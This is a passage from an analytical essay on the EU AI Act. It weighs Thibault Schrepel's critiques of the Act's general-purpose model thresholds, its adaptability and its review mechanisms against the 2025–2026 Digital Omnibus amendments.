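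Delay has so far been better documented than capture. No draft standard written for the Act reached public consultation until 30 October 2025, when one on quality management did, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The European Union acknowledged in the Digital Omnibus that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. A large firm can pay lawyers and engineers to devise its own method in the meantime, while a small one is more likely to wait, so late standards may do some of the damage that Schrepel fears from biased ones.

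### General-purpose models

Schrepel finds the same faults in the chapter on general-purpose models. The definition refers to "significant generality" and a "wide range" of tasks but sets no threshold for either. Meyers and colleagues read the same definition as largely neutral, because it describes what a model can do. They object to how the Commission's 2025 guidelines made it more precise. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They allow exceptions for models with a narrow range of abilities. Firms can now check their models against a number, but it depends on one method of building capable models.

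Training compute can be estimated with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

For small firms, the rule on modified models may matter more than either threshold. Most start-ups adapt somebody else's model. Under the guidelines' indicative test, they become providers of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The hospital vendor could therefore build its tool on a large language model without taking on the duties in this chapter, though it would still be the provider of a high-risk system.

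Firms that train their own models must document them for the authorities and for the companies that build on them. Schrepel worries about the expense for SMEs, and about firms having to guess whether those companies will have a "good understanding" of the model. A voluntary code of practice now includes a standard documentation form, which should reduce the guesswork.

Providers can avoid the documentation duties by releasing a model under a free and open-source licence and publishing its parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption is partial, because open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, though Schrepel calls it the only way to avoid the chapter's duties. He welcomes it because others can copy and develop an open model, which helps competition. He also finds the test too binary,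 since it ignores how a project accepts contributions, shares revenue and settles disputes. Those features affect who controls a project, but the exemption concerns documentation, which published technical information can partly replace. Meyers and colleagues point out that many models are only partly open, for instance because the licence forbids modification. Providers of these models may get no exemption while finding it harder to monitor how others use them.

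Schrepel objects that the systemic-risk category gives the Commission too much discretion. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations and change the threshold, and the Act does not specify which tools are "appropriate" for measuring a model's capabilities. Meyers and colleagues worry more about the threshold itself. A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model may inherit dangerous abilities while staying below the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is harmless, but under the Act this argument is meant to succeed only in exceptional cases. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a neutral measure that is harder to game. However, it would miss a dangerous model with few users, and developers can estimate compute before release.

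Schrepel notes that four models exceeded the threshold in April 2024: Gemini Ultra, GPT-4, Mistral Large and Inflection-2. Epoch AI, the research group whose data he used, had identified more than 30 by June 2025, and there are surely more now. Training at that scale has cost tens of millions of dollars, so the extra duties mostly apply to well-funded developers, which is evidence against the idea that this part of the Act protects large firms. But two of the first four models came from young companies, Mistral and Inflection, that were competing with Google and OpenAI. Smaller model developers also don't get the lower cap on fines that Article 99(6) gives other small firms. That cap covers only fines under Article 99, while the 2024 text puts fines for general-purpose models in Article 101, where the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

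## Can the Act be corrected, and have lawmakers taken up the criticism?

Schrepel doubts that the EU can correct the faults he finds in the AI Act as evidence comes in. In his 2025 article, he argues that the Commission can change little on its own except the list of high-risk uses, so most corrections would need a new law. In his later comparison of eight digital laws, he is less critical of the Act than in that article or his essays. The EU has now amended the Act, about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes, but the amendments mostly postpone duties and reduce paperwork rather than make the law more adaptive. Of the proposals Schrepel made in 2023, the one that the final Act most clearly reflects was already under negotiation when he made it.

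### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, used 14 criteria in four groups to assess eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024. The laws include the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and laws on data, computer chips, cybersecurity and the resilience of financial firms.

| Group | Criteria | The AI Act, on Schrepel's account |
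|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data; real-time monitoring; machine-readable reports | Annual reports on a few topics, such as sandboxes; no real-time or machine-readable reporting |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; fixed review dates; mandatory or optional review | Listed review criteria; yearly reviews of the bans and high-risk uses, four-yearly reviews of most other parts |
| Means of change | Type of procedure; areas open to Commission measures; parts that can change; freedom to tighten and relax | The Commission can amend annexes and some procedures; core definitions need legislation |
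| Institutional learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; stakeholder input; impact assessment | Three bodies that can feed in experience; extensive consultation; only the Commission can start a revision |

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel's short essay summarising the results, reports that about 75% of the laws require some collection of data on their effects. That figure counts even minimal requirements. In the longer paper, Schrepel writes that a vast majority of the laws oblige regulators to monitor some effects, but later that most lack systematic data collection. Both statements can be true only if the first includes laws that require no more than a yearly report on a single topic.

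He finds real-time monitoring only in the Digital Services Act, and the evidence for it is thin. The clause he cites, Article 40(7), requires the largest platforms to provide data through suitable interfaces when a regulator or an approved researcher asks for it, but does not require a continuous feed. Reviews typically come every three to five years, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act set out in any detail what a review should measure. The measures in the Chips Act include the venture capital that start-ups in the industry receive.

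Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision, which Schrepel calls a single point of failure. The EU treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation, and a regulation cannot give that right to a member state, so the restriction is weak evidence of how lawmakers drafted these particular laws. Parliament and the Council may request a proposal, but the Commission may decline.

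He also criticises the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act because their review clauses do not empower the Commission to propose amendments, but the Commission can propose them without such a clause. He counts it as a strength that six of the laws put no limit on what may be amended, but the EU legislature can amend any part of any regulation it has adopted. Both points reflect the EU's constitutional rules more than the digital laws he is assessing.

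### Four design principles

Schrepel draws his remedy from complexity science, which studies systems whose interacting parts produce patterns that nobody could deduce from the parts alone. If AI markets are such systems, lawmakers cannot foresee what they will need to regulate, so they should plan to revise the law instead of trying to write one that lasts.

He proposes that lawmakers specify in every law which provisions are essential. Only the legislature could change those, while the rest could be changed through faster procedures. The treaties already limit delegated acts to non-essential elements, but the laws rarely specify which elements those are. Regulators would also receive data continuously. Under the AI Act, a provider of high-risk systems would maintain an interface showing national authorities its error and incident rates. An expert body for each law would record what had worked,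 and a European Coordination Board would check for conflicts between the laws every three years.

The remaining principle is that more people and events should be able to trigger a review. Schrepel suggests that member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one, a figure that resembles the population share needed to block a law in the Council. Germany, France and Belgium would reach it together. The twenty least populous states have only about a quarter of the population, so a small country that noticed a problem first would need large allies. The states could force only a review, which keeps the idea within the treaties. Schrepel would, however, require the reviewer to propose changes or give reasons for making none.

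Some triggers would be automatic. For example, if small firms' compliance costs rose above a set share of revenue, their burden would be eased. But firms report those costs themselves and would have a reason to exaggerate them.

Schrepel accepts that a law which changes too easily threatens legal certainty. He proposes publishing the conditions for change in advance, so that firms can see a revision coming. He compares this with traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists. Their timing varies, but everyone still knows what a red light means. The comparison understates how hard it can be for firms to adjust. A cyclist loses a few seconds when the timing changes, but the vendor of the hospital recruitment tool might need months to redesign and retest its product.

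He also concedes that no monitoring system can observe the companies that regulation stopped people from founding. He suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, asking founders and investors about abandoned projects, and using sandboxes as experiments. But the Act's benefits can be just as hard to observe. If the vendor finds and corrects a bias because the Act made it test for one, the nurse who would have been rejected never learns that the law helped her. A regulator that looked only for missing start-ups would underestimate the Act's benefits.

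The data interface would add another fixed cost, and Schrepel himself says such costs favour large firms. He would exempt small firms or give them simpler templates, and he points out that obsolete rules are costly too. That is reasonable, but regulators would then know less about small firms, whose burden is his main concern, than about large ones.

### How rigid is the AI Act?

The AI Act does well by the standards of Schrepel's own study. He calls its combination of yearly and four-yearly reviews "arguably, unprecedented in EU digital regulation". He also singles out the law's unusually detailed review criteria and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which can recommend changes to the bans and the high-risk list. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* mentions the same features but stresses their limits, and describes both review cycles as "glacial". *Pauses Will Not Fix the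 European Union's AI Act*, another essay by Schrepel, published in The Regulatory Review, leaves out the praise.

*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), an academic paper on regulatory sandboxes, cites Schrepel for the view that the Act is potentially among the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. Readers can thus take opposite lessons from Schrepel's work. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since the Act can be more adaptive than the EU's other digital laws and still be too slow.

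Other differences are errors. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a high-risk use from Annex III if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* wrongly states that Article 7 lets the Commission add uses but not remove them. Schrepel uses this claim in the essay to show that adaptation often moves only towards stricter rules, but he describes the power correctly in his 2025 article.

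He also writes there that Article 112(10) says the Commission "may", rather than "shall", propose revisions. The 2024 text says "shall, if necessary". He is right that the Commission has discretion, since it decides what is necessary, but his argument relies on a word that is not in the clause.

Schrepel contradicts himself on general-purpose models in the 2025 article. He objects that the Commission has too much discretion over which of them pose systemic risk, then complains a few pages later that the Commission cannot directly adapt the list of general-purpose models. He also regrets that lawmakers dropped a power to update the list of techniques that defined AI in the Commission's draft, but the adopted definition has no such list, so there is less to update.

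The Commission has more power to change the Act than the 2025 article suggests, but less than a truly adaptive law would need. It can use delegated acts to change what technical documentation must contain, how providers of high-risk systems prove compliance, and when a listed system is exempt from the high-risk category. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already covers, such as employment and education, and it cannot create new bans. It could remove some hiring tools from the list if the evidence justified it, but it could not exempt providers of listed tools from keeping logs. Schrepel is right that the EU has to legislate to change the main duties.

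### What the ChatGPT episode proves

Schrepel's main example of a law overtaken by technology is the drafting of the Act itself. The original design sorted systems by purpose, and Parliament responded to ChatGPT by adding a separate regime for general-purpose models. Schrepel concludes that flexible interpretation could not have saved the original design, and that lawmakers could repair it only because they had not yet adopted the Act.

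Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives a different account. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and he helped to shape the rules he defends. He responds to unnamed "critics of the EU", not to Schrepel in particular. By his account, the Future of Life Institute and others warned about the gap in August 2021. The Slovenian presidency of the Council raised it that November, and the French presidency proposed separate treatment for general-purpose AI in 2022. By late 2022 the member states had agreed that providers should have some duties. In Uuk's view, the problem was already known when ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore.

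The dates support Uuk's account. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so its negotiators must have worked out the clauses on general-purpose AI beforehand. Schrepel overstates the roles that Parliament and ChatGPT played.

But all of this happened before the Act became law, so it does not address Schrepel's point about timing. Uuk's better reply concerns what came afterwards. The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which can be changed without a new law. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Uuk also points to the AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, and to a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the office to new systemic risks.

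These arrangements can update duties already in the Act, but they would help much less if a new kind of AI fell outside its categories. Schrepel suggests that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, already fit poorly under rules written for earlier systems. The Act still covers an agent built on a general-purpose model, however. The model's provider has duties under the chapter on such models, and an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk like any other hiring tool. It is less clear who is responsible when a user gives a general agent a high-risk task that its provider never intended.

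### The fate of the 2023 proposals

Schrepel's 2025 article recalls three of the suggestions in his 2023 working paper and reports what happened to each.

Schrepel had asked negotiators to replace the Commission's requirement that training data be "free of errors" with Parliament's June 2023 wording, "appropriately vetted for errors". The final Article 10 is softer, as he wanted, but its phrase "to the best extent possible, free of errors" comes from the Council's position of December 2022, ten months before his paper. Parliament supplied the word "sufficiently" before "representative". Both institutions had therefore abandoned the Commission's standard before his paper appeared.

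Schrepel had also proposed scaling duties to a company's number of users and reserving the strictest for the most successful firms, but lawmakers did not do this. He sees a step in that direction in Article 11, which gives SMEs a simplified documentation form, but this relief depends on a firm's size, not its number of users. A company with twenty employees and five million users would qualify. Parliament's June 2023 text already contained a documentation concession for SMEs, so this idea also predated his paper. Elsewhere, the Act includes user numbers among the factors the Commission considers when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

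His most original proposal was to make harmonised standards valid only if SMEs held at least a third of the seats in the standards bodies that adopted them. He notes that the proposal was not taken up.

Schrepel welcomes the wording of Article 10 and mentions that he had recommended something similar, but he does not claim to have changed the law, and he cites no amendment or negotiating document that relied on his paper. Academic citations show that other scholars read the paper, but they are not evidence that legislators did.

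### Draghi's pause and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, called on the EU to pause the high-risk stage of the Act until it better understood the drawbacks. Schrepel responded in The Regulatory Review that November. He shares Draghi's worry but argues that a pause "that merely delays rigid rules is no solution". He asks instead for data on outcomes and for the EU to revise the law when set thresholds are exceeded, such as a number of incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

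The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package of digital reforms, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text at first reading on 16 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. It makes the first formal amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

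The Omnibus's most important change is the postponement of duties for high-risk AI. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Omnibus also simplifies the registration of some exempt systems and extends several reliefs for SMEs to small mid-caps, which are firms with roughly 250 to 749 employees, according to CMS's description of a leaked draft of the proposal.

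Some of the changes make the law stricter. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two new bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

This record counts against two of Schrepel's claims. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* he says full legislative procedures take years, but the one that amended the Act took about eight months. In *Adaptive Regulation* he argues that static laws tend towards "irreversible stringency", because politicians find it easier to keep rules than to repeal them. Yet the EU relaxed the Act before most of its high-risk duties had applied, though the same amending law also tightened other parts of it.

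The way it happened supports him more. The Omnibus entered into force six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply, so for months firms had to prepare for a deadline that might disappear. Nobody could have data on how those duties worked in practice, and the EU acted largely because standards and national authorities were late. Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remain intact. The episode therefore shows that the EU can change dates and details quickly, but not that it could rebuild the Act's basic categories after adoption, as negotiators did beforehand for general-purpose models.

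Lawmakers considered one mechanism close to what Schrepel recommends, which would have tied the law to an observable condition. The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made those final dates the fixed start dates. This gave firms certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce the duties without them or pass another amendment.

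The outcome is closer to Draghi's request than to Schrepel's, but the missing standards were reason enough for a delay, so Draghi's request may not have caused it. The help for mid-sized firms fits Schrepel's complaint about compliance costs, but another likely origin is the Commission's May 2025 proposal to extend SME reliefs to small mid-caps in several other EU laws, including the GDPR.
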